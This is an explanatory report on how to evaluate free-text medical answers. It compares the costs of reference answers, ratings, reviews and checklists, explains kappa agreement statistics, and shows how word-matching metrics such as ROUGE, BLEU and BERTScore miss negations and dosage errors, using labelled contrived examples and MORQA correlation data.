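# Rating open-ended medical answers when reference answers are costly: methods, costs and limits

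## Open-ended medical answers and what an expert can be paid to do

Open-ended medical question answering means replying in free text to a question about health. The question may come from a patient or a clinician, and the reply from a search system, a language model or a person. Nobody can fix the correct wording of a free-text answer in advance, so a computer can't mark it the way it marks a multiple-choice exam. Someone with medical training has to read the answer, or prepare material that lets a program or a layperson judge it. Such people are scarce and charge by the hour, so much of designing an evaluation is deciding what to ask them to do.

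A member of the public wrote to the US National Library of Medicine under the subject "Ear Wax". The writer sometimes dropped peroxide into the ear, let it bubble for a couple of minutes and flushed it out with warm water, and asked, "is there harm?" The message became one of 104 test questions in LiveQA, a 2017 contest for question-answering systems that Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues describe in *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA*. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical questions for testing evaluation methods, reprints the message with its reference answer. A reference answer is one that an expert has written or approved, and evaluators compare other answers against it.

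The reference answer advises washing the outer ear with a cloth and not putting anything into the canal. It lists drops that soften wax, including mineral oil, baby oil, glycerin and hydrogen peroxide. It also describes syringing, by a physician or at home with a kit, using water at body temperature to prevent dizziness. According to the text, syringing works best 15 to 30 minutes after the drops go in. The reference answer doesn't include a yes or no to the question.

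A careful physician could accept either of two other answers. One, following Mayo Clinic, is to soften the wax with peroxide, baby oil, mineral oil or glycerin, provided the eardrum has no hole or tube in it, then wait a day or two and gently squirt in warm water with a rubber-bulb syringe. The other, following the NHS, is to put in two or three drops of olive or almond oil three or four times a day for three to five days and let the wax fall out over about two weeks, but to use no drops if the eardrum has a hole. A strict reader might want the NHS answer to mention peroxide by name, but both answers are safe, and they differ in their instructions as well as their wording. Yim and colleagues make the same point about medical answers in general.

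Research on ear drops does not establish which answer is best. A Cochrane review, *Ear drops for the removal of ear wax*, found no high-quality evidence that one type of drop works better than another. Official advice varies accordingly. MedlinePlus, the National Library of Medicine's site for patients, leaves peroxide out of its list of softeners. *Dos and Don'ts of Earwax (Cerumen)*, a handout from the American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery, advises leaving wax alone if it causes no symptoms and blocks nothing. That may be the best answer for someone who flushes their ears now and then out of habit, but it has almost nothing in common with the reference answer.

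Calling this reference an expert answer also needs some care, because Ben Abacha and colleagues collected their reference answers by hand from trusted sources, and no physician wrote this one for this patient. *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2023), which used the same test set, criticizes the references because medical experts had not revised them. The copy of the test set on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, traces the ear-wax text to the academy's website. An archived copy of the academy's leaflet from 2012, *Insight into the proper care of the ears*, has the same passage almost word for word, followed by a sentence missing from the reference, which cautions against irrigation for people with diabetes, a perforated eardrum, an ear tube or a weakened immune system. Perhaps the academy had dropped the sentence by 2017, but a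 patient with a perforated eardrum who asked about harm needed it more than any of the others.

### Four things an expert can deliver

An evaluator can hire a physician to produce any of four things for this question. The entries in the right-hand column are invented, and the review and the rating both concern the NHS answer.

| Product | The expert writes one for each | What it might look like |
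|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | question | "Usually no harm if your eardrum is intact. Do not do it if you have a hole or a tube in the eardrum. Use water at body temperature." |
| Written review | response | "Safe advice on oil drops, with the right warning about a perforated eardrum. Never says whether peroxide does harm, which is what the patient asked." |
| Rating | response | Correctness 5 out of 5, relevance 3 out of 5 |
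| Checklist | question | Does the answer say whether peroxide is harmful? Does it warn against flushing a perforated eardrum? Does it advise water at body temperature? |

An expert writes a reference answer once, and evaluators can compare every later answer with it, including answers from systems that do not exist yet. But a reference is only one good reply. It does not show what other answers would be acceptable or which of its details are essential, so a formula that scores similarity to the text may penalise a missing eardrum warning no more than a missing mention of glycerin. Buying several references per question helps somewhat. Yim and colleagues added two answers from board-certified dermatologists to each case in one of their skin-disease collections, though their LiveQA portion has only 62 references for 40 questions.

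The written review preserves the most information. A developer who reads the example in the table learns what to fix, and that the advice is safe but has a relevance problem. But nobody can average two reviews, or count how many of 300 answers were dangerous, until someone has read all the reviews and sorted the comments into categories. A reviewer who does not mention side effects may have found them well covered or forgotten to check. Reviewers also have to start again from scratch when a new model comes out.

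Ratings must also be collected again for each new model, but they are quicker to give and can be combined. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, asked six physicians to score answers to patients' questions on Likert items, which offer a few ordered options, here five from "Disagree" to "Agree". The physicians scored correctness, relevance and whether the answer communicated risks. But a score doesn't show the reason for it or where the problem is. An answer with four sound paragraphs and one dangerous sentence gets a single number for correctness, and two physicians can both choose "Neutral" with different sentences in mind. Bologna and colleagues therefore also had the physicians rate individual sentences. Those ratings show where a problem is, though not the reason for the score, and they work less well for omissions such as a missing warning, because there is no sentence to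 mark down.

With a checklist, which many papers call a rubric, the expert decides beforehand which contents matter. Unlike a reference answer, the checklist shows that the eardrum warning matters and glycerin does not, because only the warning has a line. Someone paid less than a physician, or a language model, can then check the answers against it. However, the checklist covers only what the expert foresaw. An answer could satisfy every line in the table and still recommend an ear candle, a device that the academy's leaflet links to burns and perforated eardrums. Adding the line "contains no dangerous advice" would catch the candle, but a physician would have to judge that line.

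An evaluator can later derive ratings, and probably a checklist, from a good set of written reviews, but cannot reconstruct a review from a rating alone.

### Raters who agree and are all wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores would be if the same raters repeated the rating on another day, or if other raters of the same kind did it. Bologna and colleagues tested same-rater consistency by having each physician rate six question-answer pairs at the start of the study and again at the end, but six pairs were too few for a firm result. Validity is how well scores measure the quality the evaluator wants to measure.

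Poor reliability limits validity. If one physician gives an answer 1 for correctness and another gives it 5, at least one of those scores is a bad measure of correctness. But good reliability does little to guarantee validity, as the ear-wax question shows. The LiveQA assessors, who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, had the reference answers in front of them when they graded. If a system had returned the academy's passage word for word, ending where the reference ends, any assessor would have had good reason to give it the top grade, and would have given it the same grade a week later. The assessors would have agreed perfectly on an answer that gave the patient with the perforated eardrum no warning.

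Adding assessors would not have helped, since they would all have worked from the same text. Instructions can spread an error in the same way. The one-line summary of the question in the LiveQA data reads "Is it safe to use hydrogen peroxide to remove ear wax?" It omits the warm-water flush, which is what the academy's caution concerns.

The scores alone would not reveal such a fault, so an evaluator needs outside evidence. One way to get it is to have a physician rate a sample of answers without seeing the reference. Another is to plant an answer with a known, dangerous omission and check whether the raters mark it down. Yim and colleagues gave their English-language raters the references for the skin and wound questions but left them free to disagree. For the Chinese answers, they asked the narrower question of whether each answer was consistent with the references. A sound answer with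 different content can lose marks under that instruction even if the rater follows it correctly.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Inter-rater agreement is how consistently different raters give the same answer the same score. Studies of medical answers seldom report it. Bologna and colleagues reviewed 14 studies with expert raters, and only four reported it. Researchers who report it can also make an important correction for agreement expected by chance.

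Two physicians read the same 100 answers and mark each one correct or incorrect. Each marks 90 correct. On 85 answers both say "correct", on 5 both say "incorrect", and on the remaining 10 they split, five each way. So they agree on 90%. But two people who never read the answers, and who said "correct" nine times in ten at random, would agree quite often too: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time on "correct" and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on "incorrect", 0.82 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

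kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chose each option, as in the calculation above, which gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Randolph's kappa assumes that chance would pick every option equally often. With two options, chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

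The same physicians' ratings of the same answers thus give a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 and a Randolph's kappa of 0.80, and both are correct. Cohen's kappa is low because the physicians often disagree about which answers are bad; each flagged ten, but only five were the same. This disagreement matters if the ratings are meant to catch dangerous advice, and Randolph's kappa hides it. Even the two people who never read the answers would get a Randolph's kappa of 0.64. But Cohen's kappa also falls simply because most of the answers are good. If each physician had marked half the answers incorrect and they had still agreed on 90%, Cohen's kappa would also have been 0.80.

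Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's version of kappa because, they argue, it captures agreement among experts better than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which estimate chance agreement from how often the raters used each option. Randolph's kappa also depends on the number of options. Agreement of 90% gives 0.80 with two options, 0.85 with three and 0.875 with five. Bologna and colleagues report 0.74 for the correctness of whole answers after merging their five steps into three, which means their physicians agreed about 83% of the time. A kappa is hard to interpret unless the paper names the version and the number of options, and it is better still to give the raw counts.

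For numerical scores, analysts often report the intraclass correlation instead. This is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the raters or noise.

### One answer or a whole system

An evaluator can use scores at answer level, to judge one answer, or at system level, to rank systems by their averages. For LiveQA, Ben Abacha and colleagues ranked systems by converting grades of 1 to 4 into scores of 0 to 3 and averaging them over 102 questions. The best system averaged 0.637, below the score of 1 for a single grade 2 answer. An evaluator can't tell from that average whether the system's reply about peroxide was safe.

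Random errors matter much less when rating a whole system than when rating a single answer. If a rater is off by a full grade on every answer, up or down at random, the average over 102 answers typically moves by only about 0.1 of a grade. The same error on the ear-wax answer could lead the rater to grade a dangerous reply as acceptable. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out in either case. Raters who favour long answers will favour the system that writes them, however many questions they grade.

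Studies that compare two sets of scores, such as a formula's and a physician's, usually report a rank correlation. It is 1 if both sets put the answers or systems in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version is the correlation between the two sets of rank positions. Kendall's is the share of pairs that the two sets order the same way minus the share that they order differently.

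Philips Research entered three runs in LiveQA, with average scores of 0.490, 0.441 and 0.431. Ranking them by the share of questions on which they earned grade 2 or better reverses their order, giving a rank correlation of −1. However, the top and bottom runs on that second measure differ by two questions out of 102.

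## Comparing the cost of reference answers, written reviews and ratings

An evaluator with a few dozen hours of physicians' time will usually choose ratings, because each one takes only minutes. Nobody has to choose a model answer beforehand, since a physician can give full marks for correctness to both the Mayo Clinic's advice on ear wax and the NHS's. Ratings can also be averaged directly, unlike written reviews.

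Evaluators who use ratings lose detail. A 3 out of 5 for correctness doesn't show which sentence was wrong or how dangerous the error was. Averaging the ratings hides even more. A system that averages 4.6 over 100 questions may have given 60 perfect answers and 40 slightly flawed ones rated 4, or 90 perfect answers and 10 rated 1.

The evaluator can recover some of this cheaply by counting the lowest scores as well as averaging all of them, and by asking about harm separately. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, compared language models with Rwandan clinicians and had senior doctors score every response on 11 criteria. These included how severe the harm from following the response could be and how likely it was. The evaluator can use scores like these to reserve written reviews for the worst answers.

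### The cost model

Take n questions, m systems and r experts who each judge every answer. The expert hours are then:

references = n × writing time

ratings = n × m × r × rating time

written reviews = n × m × r × reviewing time

Multiplying by the hourly fee gives the cost. Only the cost of references does not grow with m.

Bologna and colleagues timed their physicians at 239 seconds to rate one answer on all three criteria and paid them 25 dollars an hour, so each rating cost about 1.66 dollars. If three raters each rate three systems' answers to 100 questions, the evaluator needs 900 ratings, which take about 60 hours and cost about 1,500 dollars. Each further system adds 300 ratings, or about 500 dollars.

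Written reviews cost several times as much. The nearest measured time comes from *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking in which experts took about 20 minutes to fully annotate one claim. If reviewing one answer takes as long, 900 reviews take 300 hours and cost 7,500 dollars. Reviewing only the 30 worst-rated answers, once each, takes 10 hours and costs 250 dollars. This smaller review is worthwhile as long as the raters noticed the dangerous answers.

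For references, assume for the moment that each takes 30 minutes to write. A hundred of them then take 50 hours and cost 1,250 dollars, which is more than the ratings for two systems and less than the ratings for three. In general, references are cheaper when

n × writing time × fee < n × m × r × rating time × fee

The number of questions and the fee appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

m > writing time / (r × rating time)

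If a reference answer takes 1,800 seconds to write, a rating takes 239 seconds and three raters judge each answer, the threshold is 2.5 systems, so references are cheaper when three or more systems are evaluated. Doubling everyone's pay would double both costs and leave the threshold unchanged. With one rater per answer, however, the threshold rises to 7.5, and ratings are cheaper for up to seven systems.

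Hourly pay drops out of the comparison only if writers and raters earn the same. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), a study in which clinicians wrote checklists for individual cases, values their time at 100 dollars an hour. If someone paid that rate writes the references and physicians paid 25 dollars an hour do the rating, the break-even number of systems is four times as high, and references become cheaper only from the eleventh system on.

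The calculation also assumes that comparing an answer with its reference costs almost nothing. This is roughly true when a formula or a language model makes the comparison. But in *BanTMedQA*, a set of patients' questions from Bangladesh, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) had physicians score the models' answers against the references, so they paid for both the references and the scores.

### How long references take to write

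Measured writing times are well below 30 minutes. The longest come from Kenya, where Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) asked 51 doctors to answer nurses' questions about short case descriptions (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*). The doctors wrote by hand, and a typical answer took 10 to 15 minutes. A full answer had a case summary, up to three possible diagnoses, the investigations to order and a management plan.

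Shorter replies take less time to write. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, paid clinicians to write replies to patients' messages and allowed an hour for ten, or 6 minutes each. The replies averaged between 50 and 70 words. General practitioners in Bangladesh needed 2 to 3 minutes for each reference answer, and these averaged 32 words.

Using the Kenyan times in the example changes the result. The costs below are for 100 questions, with three experts per rated or reviewed answer, at 25 dollars an hour.

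| Systems | Ratings (239 seconds) | Written reviews (20 minutes) | References (10–15 minutes) | References (30 minutes, assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $2,500 | $420–625 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $420–625 | $1,250 |
| 3 | $1,500 | $7,500 | $420–625 | $1,250 |
| 10 | $5,000 | $25,000 | $420–625 | $1,250 |

At 10 minutes per reference, references are already cheaper for a single system, and at 15 minutes they are cheaper from the second.

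Combining a writing time from one study with a rating time from another is risky, because long answers take longer both to write and to rate. Ahmed and colleagues report both times for the same kind of doctor. Rating a reference as adequate or not took about a minute, so writing took two to three times as long as rating. The Kenyan writing time is 2.5 to 3.8 times the rating time that Bologna and colleagues measured, which is a similar ratio. With three raters per answer, either ratio puts the threshold at about one system. An evaluator can check the ratio for a new project in an afternoon by timing one physician who writes ten references and then rates ten answers.

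References almost immediately save more time than they take to write. Evaluators who still prefer ratings may be considering costs that the formula leaves out, or may doubt that comparing answers with a reference measures what they want to know.

### Published fees

The fee may cancel out of the threshold, but it still affects whether researchers can afford the study. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Doctor-Centric Medical AI with LLMs through Workflow-Aligned Tasks and Benchmarks*, tested Chinese-language models on tasks that doctors might hand over, from triage to follow-up plans. They paid mid-level raters 165 yuan an hour and senior raters 250 yuan, or about 23 and 35 dollars at the exchange rate in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), another study with medical raters.

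Xie and colleagues' test had 550 questions, and a single rater per question scored answers from six models, for a total of 3,300 answers. At 239 seconds each, this would take about 219 hours and cost roughly 36,000 to 55,000 yuan (5,000 to 7,700 dollars). They used GPT-4 to score 15 models on the same questions, and explain that limited resources kept the human evaluation to a subset. They limited r as well as m, and inter-rater agreement can't be calculated with only one rater per answer.

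Fees elsewhere vary more than tenfold. The fact-checkers in *Decide less, communicate more* earned 22 to 35 dollars an hour on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. *ProMedical* (2026) had licensed physicians with at least five years of practice compare two answers against detailed criteria. They received 4 dollars for about half an hour's work, or about 8 dollars an hour, which the paper calls competitive. The 900 ratings in the example would cost about 480 dollars at that rate and about 6,000 dollars at 100 dollars an hour.

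Some published prices are ambiguous. Rutunda and colleagues paid their senior doctors 9.17 dollars per "question–answer pair", but the doctors scored up to six responses to each question, one from a clinician and the rest from models. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a follow-up by the same team (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), gives the price as 9.17 dollars per response. If that is right, the ratings cost more than 55,000 dollars, because two doctors scored every response to 524 questions. If the fee instead covered all the responses to a question, the ratings cost less than 10,000 dollars.

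The difference matters when choosing between ratings and written answers. General practitioners in the same study received 5.43 dollars for writing an answer. If rating cost 9.17 dollars a response, it cost more than writing an answer, which is possible when a senior doctor has 11 criteria to consider. If it cost a sixth of that, 1.53 dollars, it cost about as much as Bologna and colleagues paid.

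The table lists the published times and prices per item, with taka converted at about 120 to the dollar. The written answers from Kenya and Rwanda were compared with the models' answers and not used as references, but writing a reference answer takes much the same work.

| Work | Study | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | Ahmed and colleagues | 2–3 min | 20 taka ($0.17) |
| Written answer | Seegmiller and colleagues | 6 min | $5.00 |
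| Written answer | Mwaniki and colleagues | 10–15 min | $3.35 |
| Written answer | Rutunda and colleagues | – | $5.43 (general practitioner), $3.80 (nurse) |
| Yes-or-no rating | Ahmed and colleagues | 1 min | 5 taka ($0.04) |
| Judging two responses | *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* | 2 min | $0.47 |
| Rating on 3 criteria | Bologna and colleagues | 4 min | $1.66 |
| Rating on 11 criteria | Rutunda and colleagues | – | $1.53 or $9.17 |
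| Checklist for one case | *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* | 18 min | $29.50 |
| Fact-check of one claim | *Decide less, communicate more* | 20 min | $7–12 |
| Detailed comparison of two answers | *ProMedical* | 30 min | $4.00 |

### Costs outside the formula

Other physicians need to review a physician's draft before they will accept it as a reference, which adds to the cost. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench test, budgeted 30 minutes for a physician to create each case and another 30 minutes for review, split equally between two reviewers. Each case cost about 11,000 yen, roughly 70 dollars.

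In Bangladesh, two more doctors rated every reference, and Ahmed and colleagues kept only the 90.2% that both accepted. This raised the cost of each usable reference from 20 taka to about 33. Two physicians scored each model answer, at 5 taka per physician, so the references cost less than the ratings only when at least four systems were compared. Without the checks and discards, the costs would have been equal at two systems. Even so, at these rates all 2,000 references and their checks cost about 60,000 taka, or 500 dollars, the same as adding one system in the worked example.

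The checking may have achieved little. Doctors rated each of the 2,000 references twice and rejected 100 each time. Only four references were rejected both times, when about five would be expected by chance. The doctors may have been catching different faults, but rejecting references at random would give about the same result. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement is indistinguishable from chance.

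The cost of reference answers also depends on how many are written for each question and who writes them. An evaluator who wants three references per question, to allow for different good answers, pays for the writing three times. Seegmiller and colleagues had three clinicians answer the same 40 messages to find out how well one clinician's reply predicts another's. If a project finds that clinicians' replies differ widely, it has a reason to buy several for each question. Specialists charge more than general practitioners, and the low price in Bangladesh partly reflects a decision to drop every question that a general practitioner could not answer with full confidence.

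Reference answers also go out of date. *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) bases its test questions on national guidelines, which makes the answers locally relevant but means they can become outdated when health ministries revise those guidelines. The Rwandan collection has 1,133 questions about malaria. If new guidance changed the treatment, rewriting all those answers at the general practitioners' fee would cost about 6,150 dollars. Ratings go out of date too, because a system that physicians rated under last year's guidance is no longer comparable with one they rate under this year's.

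Studies also spend time before and after the paid task. *Decide less, communicate more* reports that hiring five experts took four weeks and involved 117 proposals, 19 sample tasks and seven interviews. The Kenyan price of 3.35 dollars covers only the time spent answering, not the four-day workshop the doctors attended first. Raters in both Kenya and Rwanda also met to discuss scores that differed by more than one point, which adds to the time for the first reading, whether that was 239 seconds or another figure.

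### Cheap references and cheap ratings can both mislead

The Kenyan doctors' answers would have made poor references. Family physicians who did not know where each answer came from rated the doctors' answers 2.86 out of 5 on average for following guidelines, while the five language models averaged 4.25 to 4.72. For not leaving out critical information, the doctors averaged 2.58 and the models at least 4.16. More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. A formula that rewarded similarity to their answers would have lowered the models' scores for including information the doctors had left out.

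Style may explain part of the gap. In Rwanda, where the models also scored higher than the clinicians, Rutunda and colleagues noted that the raters seemed to favour structured, comprehensive responses over the clinicians' brief ones. But brevity alone would not explain a low score on guidelines. An evaluator who plans to use clinicians' answers as references should first have other physicians rate a sample of them alongside the models' answers.

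Cheap ratings have a similar weakness. When Bologna and colleagues had physicians score whole answers, those written by other physicians got 0.78 out of 1 for correctness, well below those from the two language models. When raters scored each sentence separately, the same physician answers got 0.99. The researchers suspect that whole-answer scores partly reward length, since the physicians' answers were the shortest. Raters may also have taken marks off for omissions, which sentence ratings tend to miss. Scoring six sentences took 460 seconds and cost about $3.19 per answer, nearly twice as much as a whole-answer score. But an evaluator who used only whole-answer scores would have concluded that the physicians were less accurate than the models.

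## Testing whether word-matching metrics can stand in for experts

Reference answers save money only if something cheaper than a physician compares other answers with them. The oldest way to do this is with reference-based metrics, formulas that score an answer by its similarity to a reference. A laptop can score thousands of answers this way in minutes, and a second run gives exactly the same scores. But the scores are valid only if the answers that resemble the reference are the ones experts consider good.

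Researchers test whether word-matching metrics can stand in for experts by correlating metric scores with expert ratings. The correlation is usually weak for single medical answers, but it is sometimes strong enough to be useful for ranking whole systems, depending on what the reference answers contain and how much the systems differ in quality.

### How the formulas work

BLEU, which dates from 2002, came out of machine translation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of metrics for comparing computer-written summaries with human ones. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and both build on the same quantities:

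precision = matching n-grams / n-grams in the answer

recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so an answer gains nothing by repeating "warfarin". ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE was originally a recall measure, but papers now often report F1. ROUGE-L replaces the number of matches in the formulas with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

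BLEU uses precision only. The program calculates it for runs of one, two, three and four words (p1 to p4), takes the geometric mean, and multiplies the result by a penalty for short answers:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

The brevity penalty is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − reference length / answer length). BLEU normally pools the counts from a whole test set before dividing. A single short answer often scores zero because it has no four-word match with the reference, which makes the whole product zero. Programs that score single sentences therefore add a small correction.

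Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words.
2. The program computes the cosine similarity between every token in the answer and every token in the reference. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.
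3. Each reference token takes its most similar partner in the answer, and the average of these similarities is recall. Each answer token takes its most similar partner in the reference, and that average is precision.
4. F1 combines the two averages as before.

Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues offer an optional rescaling, (score − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences. If b were 0.85, a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.40. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change the ranking of systems.

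Learned metrics are models trained to predict human ratings. To build one, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020), in *BLEURT*, first made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages. They masked words and let BERT fill the gaps, translated passages into another language and back, and dropped words at random. They then trained BERT to predict several things about each pair of original and altered passages, including its BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one text contradicted the other. Finally, they tuned the model on human ratings of translations, from about 5,000 to 150,000 depending on the year.

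### Ibuprofen and warfarin

Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. Suppose the reference answer is "do not take ibuprofen with warfarin". An answer that omits "not", "do take ibuprofen with warfarin", is dangerous. All five of its words are in the reference, so its precision is 5/5, and it covers five of the six reference words, so its recall is 5/6. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore 0.91. Three of its four word pairs are among the five in the reference, so its ROUGE-2 F1 is 0.67.

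The safe answer "avoid ibuprofen while on warfarin" shares only the two drug names with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 is 0.36, and its ROUGE-2 is 0 because no word pair matches.

| Answer | Safe? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| do take ibuprofen with warfarin | No | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| avoid ibuprofen while on warfarin | Yes | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| do not take ibuprofen with warfarin because both raise the risk of bleeding | Yes | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

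The third answer repeats the reference word for word and adds the reason. It still scores below the dangerous answer on all four metrics because the seven extra words reduce its precision.

BERTScore would probably penalize the safe paraphrase less, since it can match "avoid" with "not" or "take" at a fairly high similarity. It is less likely to detect the dangerous answer. Suppose that five reference words match at a similarity of 0.95, and that "not", which has no counterpart, matches an unrelated word at 0.60. Recall is then (5 × 0.95 + 0.60) / 6 = 0.89. In a 60-word reference with the same single omission, recall would be 0.94, because a missing "not" counts for less as the text gets longer.

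### What the metrics miss

Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024) note in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation* that neither ROUGE nor a version of BERTScore built on scientific papers is sensitive to negation. Doses pose a similar problem, because a small change in the text can greatly change the meaning. If the reference is "take 5 mg of warfarin once a day", then "take 50 mg of warfarin once a day", a tenfold overdose, gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.88, while "One 5 mg warfarin tablet daily", which gives the correct dose, gets 0.43.

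BERTScore has an option to give rare words more weight, but a missing "not" could then affect the score even less. A word's weight is −log of the share of references that contain it. If "not" occurs in half the references and "warfarin" in one in a hundred, their weights are 0.7 and 4.6.

Synonyms cause the opposite error, a lower score for a correct answer. An answer that recommends acetaminophen gets no credit for that word if the reference has "paracetamol", although they are the same drug. In an everyday example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". They developed BERTScore to address this problem, and it does help with paraphrases. But its language model learns word meanings largely from context, and opposites such as "hypertension" and "hypotension" occur in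 similar contexts. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that two medical terms are interchangeable to a doctor.

Reordering can reverse cause and effect while leaving most word pairs intact. If the reference is "the drug was stopped because the rash appeared" and the answer is "the rash appeared because the drug was stopped", ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1 and ROUGE-2 is 0.86, since six of the seven word pairs match. A harmless rearrangement of the earlier warning, "with warfarin, do not take ibuprofen", gets a lower ROUGE-2 of 0.80. ROUGE-L ranks the two correctly here, with 0.50 for the reversal and 0.67 for the harmless version, but the table shows that it does not catch a missing "not".

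The hardest failures involve whole answers. A good treatment plan, such as the NHS's oil drops for ear wax, can score poorly because it differs from the one in the reference. Yim and colleagues tested this with wound-care questions that each had three reference answers from doctors. They held one answer back and scored it against the other two, as if a system had written it. The doctors judged 97.5% of their colleagues' answers acceptable, but in English those answers averaged 0.05 on BLEU, 0.44 on ROUGE-L and 0.66 on BERTScore. A system that answered as well as the doctors could therefore get scores that suggest its answers are poor.

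Answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did at least as well on all three metrics, though experts gave them only 0.86. The metrics and the experts disagreed more on the Chinese version of the test. GPT-4o scored 0.50 on ROUGE-L and the doctors scored 0.23, while experts gave GPT-4o 0.66 and the doctors 0.975. GPT-4o's answers had three references to match and the doctors' had two, which may explain some of the difference but hardly a reversal of that size.

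An omission lowers an answer's score according to the number of missing words, however important they are. The invented ear-wax reference from earlier has 28 words. An answer that copies it but leaves out "or a tube", and so doesn't warn patients with an ear tube, scores 0.94 on ROUGE-1. An answer that leaves out only "Use water at body temperature" scores 0.90. The first omission is more dangerous, since water at the wrong temperature mainly causes dizziness.

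The effect of an answer's length also depends on whether the evaluator uses precision, recall or F1. Adding the useful explanation about bleeding lowers precision but not recall, though an answer can get high recall simply by mentioning everything. Hijazi and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared metrics with human scores for biomedical answers from BioASQ, a yearly question-answering contest. The precision version of their scientific BERTScore had a rank correlation of 0.49 with ratings of how much of an answer the known answers supported, but only 0.18 with ratings of how much of the known answers it covered. For the recall version, the figures were 0.28 and 0.33. An evaluator who worries about omissions should therefore at least look at recall separately.

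### MORQA: correlations with 16,041 expert judgments

Contrived examples show that a metric can fail but not how often it does. For that an evaluator needs real answers with expert ratings, and MORQA, the collection that Yim and colleagues built, has 16,041 such judgments. The questions come from four sources:

| Source | Questions | Language | Test questions | System answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
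| DermaVQA | Skin problems, with photographs | English and Chinese | 100 | 300 |
| WoundcareVQA | Wounds, with photographs | English and Chinese | 93 | 279 |
| LiveQA | Consumer health questions | English | 40 | 233 |
| MedDialog | Online consultations with doctors | Chinese | 259 | 777 |

GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers for every dataset except LiveQA, for which Yim and colleagues reused the answers and grades from the 2017 contest. Two dermatologists rated the English skin answers, and a general surgeon and an emergency physician rated the English wound answers. All four gave scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for overall quality and for five narrower criteria, including factual accuracy and completeness. One graduate of a Chinese medical school, who had no residency training and was not practising, rated all the Chinese answers on the same scale, but for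 writing style and consistency with the references.

The table below gives the average of three correlation coefficients (Kendall's, Spearman's and Pearson's) between each metric's scores and the experts' scores. The experts' scores are for overall quality in English and for factual consistency in Chinese. The last four rows are for model judges, which are language models instructed to score answers. Here, they were also given the reference answers.

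| Metric | Skin, English | LiveQA, English | Wounds, English | Skin, Chinese | MedDialog, Chinese | Wounds, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| BLEU (multi-reference version) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore (best-matching reference) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
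| BLEURT (best-matching reference) | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Prometheus 2 (small judge) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

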